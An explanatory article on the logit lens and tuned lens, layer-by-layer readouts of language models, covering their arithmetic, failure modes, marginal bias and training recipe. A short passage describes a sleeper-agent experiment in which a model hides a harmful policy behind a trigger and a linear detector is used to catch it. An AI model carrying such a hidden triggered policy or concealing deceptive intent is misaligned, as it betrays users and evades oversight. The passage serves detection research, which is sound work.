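# The tuned lens: trained layer-by-layer readouts of language models, and how they can distort what they read

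## How a language model's layers lead to a next-word prediction

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Current models compute these probabilities by passing long lists of numbers through dozens of layers, and only the last stage produces output a person can read. The tuned lens is a method for reading the numbers between two layers as though they were already a prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* as a refinement of the logit lens, an older technique that applies the model's own output step to those numbers without any additional training. Researchers disagree about what such a reading is evidence for, and following the disagreement requires a little arithmetic and some care about what it means for a layer to "contain" an answer.

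### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The examples below treat every token as a whole word.

Each position in the text has its own vector, a list of numbers of fixed length d. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, this vector starts as an embedding (a learned vector for the token at that position) and then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one position after a given layer. Belrose and colleagues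 write the step from one layer to the next as

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where h_l is the hidden state at layer l and F_l(h_l) is the update that the layer's two parts compute. (The notation leaves out the other positions, which attention also draws on.) The important symbol is the plus sign. A layer adds something to the vector it receives, so the hidden state at any depth equals the embedding plus the sum of all updates so far.

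Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all layers exchange information. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and they saw hints that some components do this. The layers share limited space in the stream. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

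Nobody can tell what a hidden state represents by looking at its entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a single entry need not mean anything by itself. The content also changes with depth. According to Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the stream mostly represents the current token in the lower layers and usually represents the following token in the highest.

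### From the last hidden state to a probability

Suppose a toy model receives the prompt "The capital of the country where Machu Picchu stands is". The model has two layers, hidden states of four numbers and a vocabulary of three words, "Lima", "Peru" and "the". The numbers in this example are invented. At the last position of the prompt, the embedding is h_0 = (1, 0, 1, 0). The first layer adds (0, 2, −1, 1), which gives h_1 = (1, 2, 0, 1). The second layer adds (2, 1, −1, −2), which gives the last hidden state, h_2 = (3, 3, −1, −1).

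The output step begins with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then rescales and shifts the entries by learned amounts, a step the toy model leaves out. The entries of h_2 have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so the result is (1, 1, −1, −1). Doubling every number in h_2 would give the same result, because normalisation discards the vector's overall size but keeps the pattern of its entries.

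The model then applies the unembedding, its final matrix, which has one column for each word in the vocabulary. To get a word's score, or logit, it multiplies the normalised vector by that word's column, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, here 11.11.

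| Word | Column of the unembedding | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| Peru | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| the | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The last column of the table is the final distribution, the next-token probabilities that the whole model outputs. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them. Lima's logit is one higher than Peru's, which makes Lima about 2.7 times as probable. Real models do the same computation at a larger scale. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example, has 126 layers, hidden states of 16,384 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its unembedding holds roughly 2.1 billion numbers.

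The output step can also be applied to h_1, because h_1 has four entries, like h_2. It is less clear whether the result would mean anything, because training fitted the output step only to the last hidden state.

### Measuring how far apart two predictions are

Suppose that some method of reading h_1 returns 0.10 for Lima, 0.80 for Peru and 0.10 for the. The usual measure of how far this lies from the final distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a distribution P and an approximation Q it is

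KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over all words x. With P as the final distribution and logarithms to base 2, the three terms are

0.665 × log₂(0.665/0.10) + 0.245 × log₂(0.245/0.80) + 0.090 × log₂(0.090/0.10) = 1.82 − 0.42 − 0.01 = 1.39 bits.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.96 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions give every word the same probability. It is not symmetric, so swapping P and Q in this example gives a different value, 1.11 bits. Each word is weighted by its probability under P, so the divergence is largest when the model's output gives a word high probability and the reading gives it little, as with Lima here.

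A large divergence can occur even when the method reads the layer accurately. If h_1 contained "Peru" and nothing yet about Lima, an accurate reading would still differ greatly from the final distribution.

Perplexity measures how well a model's predictions match the actual text, with lower values being better. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the text, adjusted for length. For a text of n tokens, this is the probability of the whole text raised to the power −1/n. If a model gives the two actual next words of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. The model does as well as someone guessing evenly among four words each time. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models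 that split text into tokens differently, but the layers of a single model use the same tokens, so they can be compared.

A reading can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. When a model is confidently wrong, a reading that reproduces its mistake has a low KL divergence from the final distribution but a high perplexity on the text.

### Affine maps and probes

A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix, so each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. An affine map does this and then adds a fixed vector, so x becomes Ax + b. With single numbers, 3x is linear and 3x + 2 is affine. An affine map can rotate, stretch or shift a set of vectors, or collapse them along some directions. Unlike a feedforward network, it cannot make the effect of one input number depend on the value of another.

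A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from the hidden states of a larger model, whose weights they keep frozen. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the linear probe's prediction as g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, training adjusts W and b, and g is usually softmax when the task is to choose among categories. The target might be a word's part of speech or, for the tuned lens, the larger model's own final distribution.

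*What do your logits know?* (2026) lists earlier work in which probes recovered syntactic trees, facts about the world and the truth or falsity of statements from hidden states. It is less clear what such results prove. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records a common worry that complex probes may infer features the network never uses. Barez and colleagues describe one control, which is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may account for the result.

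*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that finding information in a hidden state is, strictly speaking, not a discovery. It starts from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that computing on data cannot create information about anything outside it. A model's vectors for a sentence therefore hold no more information about, say, its grammar than the sentence does, and under a mild assumption they hold no less. Probing the raw text would be enough to show that the information is there. An interesting finding therefore has to concern how easily a simple probe can extract the information, or what the model does with it.

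### Extraction, use and prediction

When a readout of layer 20 shows the word "Lima", someone may be making any of three claims.

- Extraction: a reader can recover information about the model's output from the layer.
- Use: the model's later layers draw on that information in producing the output.
- Prediction: the layer already holds the information as a prediction of the next word.

A successful probe establishes only that a model's internal state carries some information, and the model may not use it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, a philosophical paper, illustrates this with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and also about the kind of ink available at the factory where it was printed. Only the information about the streets helps its owner get around, so on Yetman's account the map represents the streets but not the ink.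 In his sense, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

To test for use, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. One method takes the direction w that a probe has found and subtracts from the hidden state whatever lies along it:

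h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model's output then changes in the expected way, the information mattered. If it does not, the information may still have mattered, as Barez and colleagues note, because the model may hold a second copy of it or reach the answer by another route.

A readout can also predict what later layers will compute, which is easy to miss. Suppose that a middle layer represents Machu Picchu's country as Peru, and that a later layer converts countries into capitals. If the directions for the countries are distinct enough, a matrix fitted to the middle layer can map the direction for Peru to the direction that the unembedding scores as Lima, and do the same for Kenya and Nairobi. The readout will then show "Lima" at the middle layer, correctly predicting the model's output. The readout extracts information that is present in the layer, and the model uses that information, since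 replacing Peru with Kenya in the hidden state changes the answer to "Nairobi". But the middle layer doesn't contain the capital, because the matrix itself converts the country into its capital.

Belrose and colleagues assume that this gap is small. They view each layer as incrementally updating a "latent prediction" of the next token, which a suitable translation would reveal. If this is true of a given layer, a good readout shows what the layer currently predicts. If the layer holds intermediate material instead, the same readout may show what the model will eventually predict. The dispute over trained lenses is about which of the three claims a readout supports. A close match to the final distribution is evidence that the final prediction can be extracted from the layer, and interventions bear on whether the model uses the extracted information. Showing that the readout is the layer's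 current prediction also requires independent grounds for saying what the layer has worked out so far, which are much harder to get.

### Why read the layers at all

One reason to read a model's layers is to see how an answer forms. The output shows only that the model wrote "Lima". A trustworthy reading of every layer could also show whether Peru appeared along the way, at which layer "Lima" became the top prediction, and whether a different answer had been the top prediction earlier. This requires a readout that shows each layer's own state, so extracting information from the layer is not enough.

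The other reason is to detect information that the model leaves out of its output. *What do your logits know?* cites a study in which probes recovered the correct answer from the hidden states of models that had written a false one. Barez and colleagues list intentions hidden from outputs, such as deception, among the problems that most require looking inside a model. They describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a harmful policy that appears only when its prompt contains a trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple linear detector from pairs of prompts in which the assistant answered yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. Those prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the detector still separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing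 scores 50%. Barez and colleagues stress that this kind of alarm only requires the information to be present. It matters little whether the model uses the direction that the detector found, or whether the hidden state amounts to a prediction.

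## 2020 to 2021: reading layers directly with the model's own output step

nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post from August of that year, reported a simple experiment on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. The pseudonymous author took hidden states from the middle of the model and put them through the output step that GPT-2 normally applies only to the last one. Much of what came out was recognisable as guesses at the next word. The post called the technique the "logit lens".

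### The formula

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the model's logits depend on the hidden state at any layer l plus all the updates still to come. In the notation of Belrose and colleagues, with W_U for the unembedding,

logits = LayerNorm[h_l + F_l(h_l) + … + F_L(h_L)] W_U

where F_L is the last layer's update. The logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero:

LogitLens(h_l) = LayerNorm[h_l] W_U

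Softmax follows as usual.

In the toy model of the previous section, the hidden state after the first layer was h_1 = (1, 2, 0, 1). Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.71, so normalisation gives (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0). Multiplying this by the columns for "Lima", "Peru" and "the" gives logits of 0, 1.41 and −1.41, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.187, 0.768 and 0.045. "Peru" is therefore the most likely token in the lens's first-layer readout, while "Lima" is the most likely in the final distribution. The readout's KL divergence from the final distribution is 0.90 bits.

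This reading makes sense only because the invented first layer happened to write along the direction that the unembedding scores as "Peru". A real layer might encode the country along another direction, and the lens would then return an unrelated word. Barez and colleagues say the method's critical limitation is its assumption that a middle layer's hidden state is already in the format the output step expects.

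### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The post mostly used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. One of its test texts was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. For each position and layer, nostalgebraist plotted the top word, its logit and the rank of the model's final top word.

Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave what the post calls shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though some texts skipped a phase. After "GPT-3, an", early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the reading changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma, which was the model's own answer, but the actual next word was "billion". By the middle layers, the eventual top word usually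 ranked near the top, even where the order and probabilities of the leading candidates had not yet settled. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) describes the same progression in GPT-2, with a correct guess forming around the middle layers and later layers raising its probability.

The post also found that, measured by KL divergence from the final distribution, the hidden state after GPT-2's first layer already looked more like the output than the input. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn words into embeddings and, transposed, to turn the last hidden state into logits, so readings could have resembled the current word at first and gradually shifted to the next word, as nostalgebraist had expected. The post speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space".

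Readers of the post objected that KL divergence is not a distance, so a large drop in divergence from the output need not mean a large move away from the input. They proposed measuring from the input too. When nostalgebraist did so in an addendum, the jump after the first layer was considerably smaller. The current word often still ranked high, in the hundreds or low thousands out of a vocabulary of 50,000. The input had faded much less abruptly than the first plots suggested.

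A copying example shows the same difficulty. The prompt said that when people say "plasma" they sometimes mean a state of matter, and then began a second sentence, "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma", but the lens ranked the word quite low at that position until the very last layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere, or it could not have copied it. A likely place is the position where "plasma" first occurred, since the addendum found that later layers preserved it strikingly well there. Attention may have fetched it near the end. Alternatively, the middle layers at the final position may already have held the word in a form the unembedding does not score as "plasma". The lens cannot distinguish these cases. Barez and colleagues describe a similar pattern in induction tasks, where a model has to continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text.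 In these tasks, the readings can stay spread evenly over many words until the last few layers.

A word's absence from the readings is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, also warns that later layers may overwrite the word that ranks highest at layer 10.

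### Why it works at all

A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 does and still be unreadable with the lens. Each layer could rotate the whole vector before doing anything else, and later layers could undo the rotation. This would lose no information, but multiplying a middle hidden state by the unembedding would give gibberish. The post gave two reasons why training does not produce such a model.

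Two features of the model and its training would together explain why neighbouring layers resemble each other and why the readings move smoothly towards the output. The first is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so keeping the same basis (the same assignment of directions to meanings) is the default, and a layer has to learn any change of basis. The second is weight decay, a training penalty that grows with the square of each weight. A single weight of 10 adds 100 units of penalty, whereas ten weights of 1 add 10 in total, so the penalty favours spreading a change over many layers in small steps.

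Belrose and colleagues later found evidence that fits this account. They removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B, another language model, one at a time, and perplexity hardly rose except when they removed the first layer. Small steps from layer to layer would produce this result, and the first layer's larger effect resembles the jump that nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2.

But this explanation describes only a tendency, and an earlier paper had already found an exception. Some months before the blog post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had applied essentially the same method in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*. BERT is trained to fill in blanked-out words, so at a position with no blank the natural output is the word already there. Kao and colleagues fed complete sentences to several BERT-type models and decoded every layer with the trained output step. In most of the models, the layers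 above the embedding recovered more than 80% of the input words. BERT-large fell short of this, and its early layers did much worse than those of the smaller BERT-base. Because both models have residual connections and layer normalisation, Kao and colleagues concluded that these features alone could not account for the method's success, and they left the cause open.

### Models on which it fails

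GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models from the research group EleutherAI, exposed the problem in models of GPT-2's own kind. In May 2021 nostalgebraist published a notebook that tried the lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Belrose and colleagues, it found that direct decoding extracted little of use from GPT-Neo. The notebook therefore introduced an extended lens, which keeps the model's last layer and drops only the layers in between:

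LogitLens_ext(h_l) = LayerNorm[h_l + F_L(h_l)] W_U

If the last layer converts the stream into the format that the unembedding expects, running that layer before the unembedding should correct the reading. In a note added to the original post, nostalgebraist wrote that this variant "dramatically helps" with some models. Belrose and colleagues judged it only partly successful. They gave GPT-Neo-2.7B the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer and saw no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

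Some of the improvement near the top is automatic. When h_l is the vector that the last layer normally receives, the extended lens is the same as the model, so its reading matches the final distribution whatever the vector contains. When h_l comes from an earlier layer, the last layer receives a kind of vector it wasn't trained on, and we have no particular reason to expect a sensible update from it.

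The lens fails in a different way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, the smallest of a family from Meta. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of these models' layers, the lens's top word was often the current input word instead of a plausible continuation. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the lens also gave that word a very high probability at many layers and positions. Returning the input word counted as success for BERT, but it makes the reading ambiguous for a model that predicts the next word. If the text so far ends in "very" and the lens shows "very" at layer 10, the layer may be predicting a repetition, as in "very, very cold", or it may still be encoding the word it was given. The readings almost never looked like the input in GPT-2, so a rule of interpretation learned on GPT-2 would mislead on BLOOM. The kind of information the lens returns can also change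 from layer to layer within one model.

Researchers still use the logit lens, mostly with restrictions. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses it only on the last ten layers because readings from earlier layers can be poorly calibrated. It takes these readings as evidence that a word can be decoded, but not that the word affects the output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) says it is well established that the method is unfaithful at early layers.

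### Marginal bias

Belrose and colleagues also looked for a failure that is harder to notice than an unreadable word. The lens may systematically favour some words over others, even when individual readings look reasonable.

To measure it, they take a large corpus and average the lens's probability for each word v over all positions. Call the result q_l(v), the lens's marginal probability for v at layer l. Averaging the model's own output in the same way gives p(v). They call the lens unbiased if

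q_l(v) = p(v) for every word v,

and measure the departure from this as KL(p ‖ q_l). This is the marginal bias. It compares only the averages, and ignores whether the lens is right at any particular position.

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the marginal bias of the logit lens was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even in the extended form. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives words one sixteenth of the probability the model gives them, taking the geometric average over words drawn at random from the model's average output. At 5 bits, the fraction is one thirty-second. Belrose and colleagues found a difference of only 0.0068 bits by the same measure between the final outputs of two Pythia models, even though one had 160 million parameters and the other 12 billion.

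A low marginal bias doesn't prove that a lens is good. A lens that ignored the hidden state and returned p(v) at every position would have zero marginal bias, but it would be useless for studying layers. A high marginal bias does show that the lens estimates the model's final output poorly, and that some of its error is systematic enough for a fixed correction to remove. The tuned lens includes such a correction.

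### Could the trajectory be a belief under revision?

In describing the logit lens, nostalgebraist wrote of what GPT "believes" after each step. Belrose and colleagues argue that marginal bias makes it hard to interpret the sequence of readings as a belief that improves as evidence comes in.

Their premise is a theorem of probability. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) states it as the rule that the average of the beliefs you expect to hold after seeing some evidence must equal the belief you hold now. For example, if a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and is about to check a barometer that is equally likely to indicate rain or dry weather, and a rain reading would raise the estimate to 0.9, then a dry reading must lower it to 0.3. If the forecaster instead expected the estimate to average 0.8 after the reading, it should already be 0.8.

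We can treat the reading at layer l as a belief about the next word, and the final distribution as the better-informed belief that replaces it. In each context, the probability that the reading gives a word should then equal the average final probability expected from the information in that layer. Averaged over the whole corpus, this requirement becomes q_l(v) = p(v), the condition for zero marginal bias, and a lens that is 4 bits off is far from meeting it.

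Belrose and colleagues express the violation as a bet. Suppose the lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.1%, while the model gives it 5% and "the" does come next about 5% of the time. A gambler could buy tickets that pay a dollar whenever the next word is "the", at prices set by the lens. On average, each ticket would cost a tenth of a cent and return five cents. The profit would grow without limit as the gambler placed more bets, and the gambler would need to know only which words the lens underrates.

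A trajectory can tend to move in one direction without breaking the rule, which constrains the average of the later beliefs but not how often they rise. A forecaster at 0.8 may expect to move to 0.85 in four cases out of five and to 0.6 in the fifth, which averages 0.8. Plots in which the eventual top word climbs steadily from layer to layer are therefore compatible with rational updating, especially since that word is chosen with hindsight. Marginal bias is a stronger objection because it concerns the averages themselves.

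How irrational a biased trajectory is depends on how the bet exploits it. A strict Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes losses that a bookmaker can arrange from the agent's beliefs alone from losses that require superior factual knowledge. The first kind indicates a defect in the agent's own evaluations, but the second may show only that someone else knew more. Each logit lens reading is a proper probability distribution, so no one can make a strict Dutch book against a single reading. The gambler wins by knowing how the later layers or the actual text will turn out on average.

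Other Dutch book arguments concern beliefs held at different times, which is closer to the case of layers. One supports the principle of Reflection, which asks agents to defer now to the opinions they will hold later. Many philosophers dispute this principle. For example, someone who has just taken a drug that will convince them they can fly should not adopt that belief in advance. Deferring makes sense only when the later opinion is better. We can reasonably assume that it is better in a language model, because training fitted the final distribution to real text.

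The word "evidence" is also an imperfect fit, because a model gets no new information about the world after the prompt arrives. Its layers work only with what was already in the prompt or the weights. Processing by more layers resembles thinking longer about the same facts, which an ideal Bayesian would not need to do. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out that the strict standard requires an agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

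Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker test instead. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices, and the reasoner passes if no trading strategy that a computer can run in reasonable time makes unlimited profits at bounded risk. They show that a reasoner can pass this test, and that one which does obeys a version of the conservation rule for thinking as well as for observing. Its present probability for a statement approaches the probability it expects to assign after more thought. Their longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), which Belrose and colleagues cite, derives the same result. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited time, and they acknowledge that convergence may be slow, so it sets no standard for a 32-layer model to meet by layer 12. The logit lens's error still counts against it because the error is so simple. A fixed preference for some words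 over others is about the easiest pattern a trader could find, and even a modest reasoner should have corrected it.

These findings describe the lens's readings, and they apply to the layers themselves only if the lens reads them correctly. A 4-bit bias may come entirely from decoding hidden states in the wrong basis, in which case the layers might still hold well-behaved predictions that a better lens would reveal. Belrose and colleagues take this view, which is why they trained a replacement. Some layers may also hold no prediction of the next word yet, like the middle layer that had reached Peru but not Lima. Over a corpus full of questions about capitals, an accurate reading of such a layer would show too many countries and too few capitals. A gambler could profit from that bias even though the layer held no prediction of the next word.

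## March 2023: the tuned lens and how it is trained

The tuned lens keeps the logit lens's output step and adds a small trained correction before it. The correction consists of a constant vector and a matrix, each of which addresses a different way direct decoding can misread a layer.

### A learned constant in place of zero

The logit lens replaces the remaining layers' updates with zero, which Belrose and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The sum of these updates varies by position, but its average over many texts need not be zero, and a model may come to rely on that average as a fixed offset. A hidden state from a middle layer lacks this offset, so it is unlike the vectors that the output step received during training.

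Suppose there are only two possible next words, "the" and one rival, and the layers after layer 10 always raise the logit of "the" by 3 relative to the rival's. At a position where the two logits are equal at layer 10, the logit lens gives each word a probability of 0.50, while the model's output gives "the" e³/(e³ + 1) = 0.95 and the rival 0.05. At another position, the rival's logit is 2 higher at layer 10, so the logit lens gives "the" only 0.12. The later layers turn this deficit of 2 into a lead of 1, so the model gives "the" 0.73, and the logit lens has the wrong top word. Adding 3 to the layer 10 logit of "the" would correct both readings.

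Belrose and colleagues therefore replace the zero with a vector b_l that training can adjust:

LogitLens_debiased(h_l) = LogitLens(h_l + b_l)

There is one such vector per layer, and it is the same for every text and position. In the example, b_l would point in the direction that raises the score of "the" against its rival. (With real models the shift in the logits varies a little, because normalisation comes between the vector and the scores.)

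A constant vector cannot account for what the later layers add when that depends on the context. In the toy model from the first section, the second layer added (2, 1, −1, −2) to the hidden state of the prompt about Machu Picchu. With b_1 set to that vector, the lens would reproduce the model's output on this prompt exactly, but it would also push the reading towards "Lima" on a prompt about Kenya.

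### A matrix to change the basis

A layer may also store its content along different directions from those the output step uses. Suppose the toy model's first layer stored the same four numbers with the second and third swapped, as (1, 0, 2, 1) instead of (1, 2, 0, 1). The logit lens would then give "Peru" 0.045 instead of 0.768, and "the" 0.768 instead of 0.045. A matrix that swaps the two entries back corrects this for every input, but adding a constant vector cannot, because the amount to add or subtract differs from one hidden state to the next.

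To see whether real layers differ in this way, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each entry of the vector varies across tokens and how each pair of entries varies together. They measured the similarity of two such matrices as

⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. The overall size of the hidden states does not affect this measure. The similarity fell steadily as the number of layers between the two grew. They call this change in encoding representational drift. The covariance at the final layer also often differed sharply from that of the layers just before it, so the logit lens may misread even those.

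The steady drift became visible only after the researchers set aside two entries of the hidden state. Transformer hidden states often contain a few entries with far larger variance than the rest, which earlier researchers had named "rogue dimensions". In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. Rogue dimensions are unevenly spread across layers, so a lens suited to layers with them can fail at a layer without them, and vice versa.

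In the toy model, one such entry can change the top word. Raising the last number of the hidden state (1, 2, 0, 1) from 1 to 41 changes the reading from 77% "Peru" to 51% "the". All three columns of the toy unembedding have a zero in that place, so the number doesn't directly affect any word's score, but it raises the mean and standard deviation that normalisation uses. Subtracting a constant 40 would be enough if the entry were always 41, but it varies, so the correction needs a matrix that can shrink or remove it.

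With the matrix A_l added, the formula is complete:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l) = LayerNorm[A_l h_l + b_l] W_U

Belrose and colleagues call the pair (A_l, b_l) the translator for layer l. The documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* library gives a similar reason for using translators, which is that representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from layer to layer. An affine map can undo all three of these changes.

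A translator works on one position at a time, so unlike attention, it cannot bring in information from other positions. If GPT-2 does not copy the word "plasma" from earlier in the text until its last layers, a translator at a middle layer can predict the word only from what the vector at its own position already contains.

### Why the target is the model's own output

Training adjusts each translator to minimise the average KL divergence between the final distribution and the lens's reading:

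minimise over A_l and b_l: E[ KL( final distribution ‖ TunedLens_l(h_l) ) ]

where E is the average over positions in the training text. Researchers call this kind of training distillation, because one system learns to imitate the full output probabilities of another. Each position supplies a target for every word in the vocabulary, so the translator learns from the runners-up as well as from the top word.

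Belrose and colleagues train the translators on the model's outputs rather than on the next word in the text, because training on the text would reward a translator for learning things that the model has not learned. Suppose a model wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its middle layers may still hold enough information about Australia for a translator trained on real text to arrive at Canberra, especially if the text names the capital often. The lens could then show "Canberra" at layer 15, and a reader would conclude that the model had the right answer at that layer and later lost it. Training on the model's outputs does not reward the lens for producing "Canberra", since the model gives that word little probability.

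The target does not give the same protection against a matrix that performs the later layers' computation itself, like the one in the first section that mapped countries to their capitals.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, point out that concept probes need labelled examples of each concept, whereas a lens needs only text and the model. Once trained, the same lens can serve many analyses.

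### The training recipe

The language model stays frozen during training. The training program runs a batch of text through it and records the hidden state after every layer, along with the final distribution at each position. It passes each hidden state through that layer's translator, then through the model's own normalisation and unembedding, and computes the KL divergence from the final distribution. It then uses the gradient of this divergence to adjust A_l and b_l. Each layer has its own loss, so a single run can train all the translators at once.

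Each translator starts as the identity transform, with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero. Before the first step, then, the tuned lens is exactly the logit lens. According to *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), which reused the published lenses, the released code computes

h + (W h + b)

so the stored matrix W is the difference between A_l and the identity. Anyone who analyses the stored weights has to add the identity back first. It also means that weight decay, which shrinks the stored numbers, pulls the translator towards the logit lens and not towards a matrix of zeros.

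Belrose and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly over 250 steps. Each step uses 262,144 (2^18) tokens, in 128 chunks of 2,048, and the whole run uses about 65.5 million. They set weight decay to 10^−3 and cap the length of the gradient at 1, so no single batch can move a translator very far.

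They lowered the starting learning rate to 0.25 for lenses that keep the model's last layer, as in the extended logit lens. They kept the last layer for GPT-Neo, left it out for GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, and tried BLOOM with and without it. The translator lowered perplexity on BLOOM in both cases, so it corrects something that running the last layer does not.

Where available, part of the validation set from the model's own pretraining, which its developers had held back, was used to train the lens. Evaluation used a separate sample of 16.4 million tokens. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation set, so the validation set of the Pile, a large open text collection, was used instead. The Tuned Lens library's tutorial, *Training and evaluating lenses*, similarly uses the Pile's validation split for training and its test split for evaluation with Pythia.

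Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight Nvidia A40 graphics processors. Smaller equipment also works, at least for small models. A public training log, Levmckinney's *pythia-160m-deduped* (2023), records a run for the 160-million-parameter Pythia that took 3 hours and 39 minutes on a single A10. Belrose and colleagues also released trained lenses for common models, because the tuned lens's main disadvantage compared with the logit lens is that it needs training.

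### How many numbers a translator has

For a model with hidden states of d numbers, a translator has d² + d parameters. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B has d = 4,096, so each translator has about 16.8 million parameters. With 32 layers, the whole lens has 537 million, roughly a fifteenth as many as the model.

A lens could instead learn a new unembedding for every layer, as some earlier probes of image classifiers did. For LLaMA-3-8B, each unembedding matrix would have 525 million parameters (128,256 × 4,096), and the full set would be about twice as large as the model. The table gives the same calculation for three models whose dimensions Pettyjohn and colleagues list.

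| Model | d | Vocabulary | Layers | All translators | New unembedding at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 12 | 7.1 million | 463 million |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 32 | 537 million | 16.8 billion |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | 80 | 5.4 billion | 84.1 billion |

Belrose and colleagues found that a new unembedding, besides being larger than a translator, needs considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often ends with worse perplexity. Ignoring normalisation, a new unembedding with a bias could compute anything that a translator followed by the old unembedding computes, so the difference can't be due to a lack of capacity. The translator is easier to train because the frozen unembedding already contains what the model has learned about each word, including rare words, while a new matrix has to preserve or relearn this from far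 less text.

Some researchers train the larger matrices anyway. *L³* (2026), a paper that proposes a new type of model layer, trains a new normalisation and unembedding at each depth, starting from the model's own. It uses only about 4.2 million tokens but passes over them 500 times, so counting repeats, it trains on 32 times as many tokens as Belrose and colleagues' recipe.

### Using a translator on another layer or model

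If encodings drift gradually, a translator trained for one layer should work acceptably on neighbouring layers. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B by applying every translator to every other layer. They define the transfer penalty from layer l to layer l′ as the rise in cross-entropy loss when the translator for l is applied to l′ instead of l. The penalties were quite low overall, and lowest between nearby layers.

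The penalties and the covariance similarities had a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, of −0.78, so translators transferred best between layers whose hidden states vary in similar ways. This gives some support to the idea that the translators correct drift. But both the penalty and the similarity also depend on how far apart the two layers are, and the correlation cannot separate the effect of covariance from that of distance.

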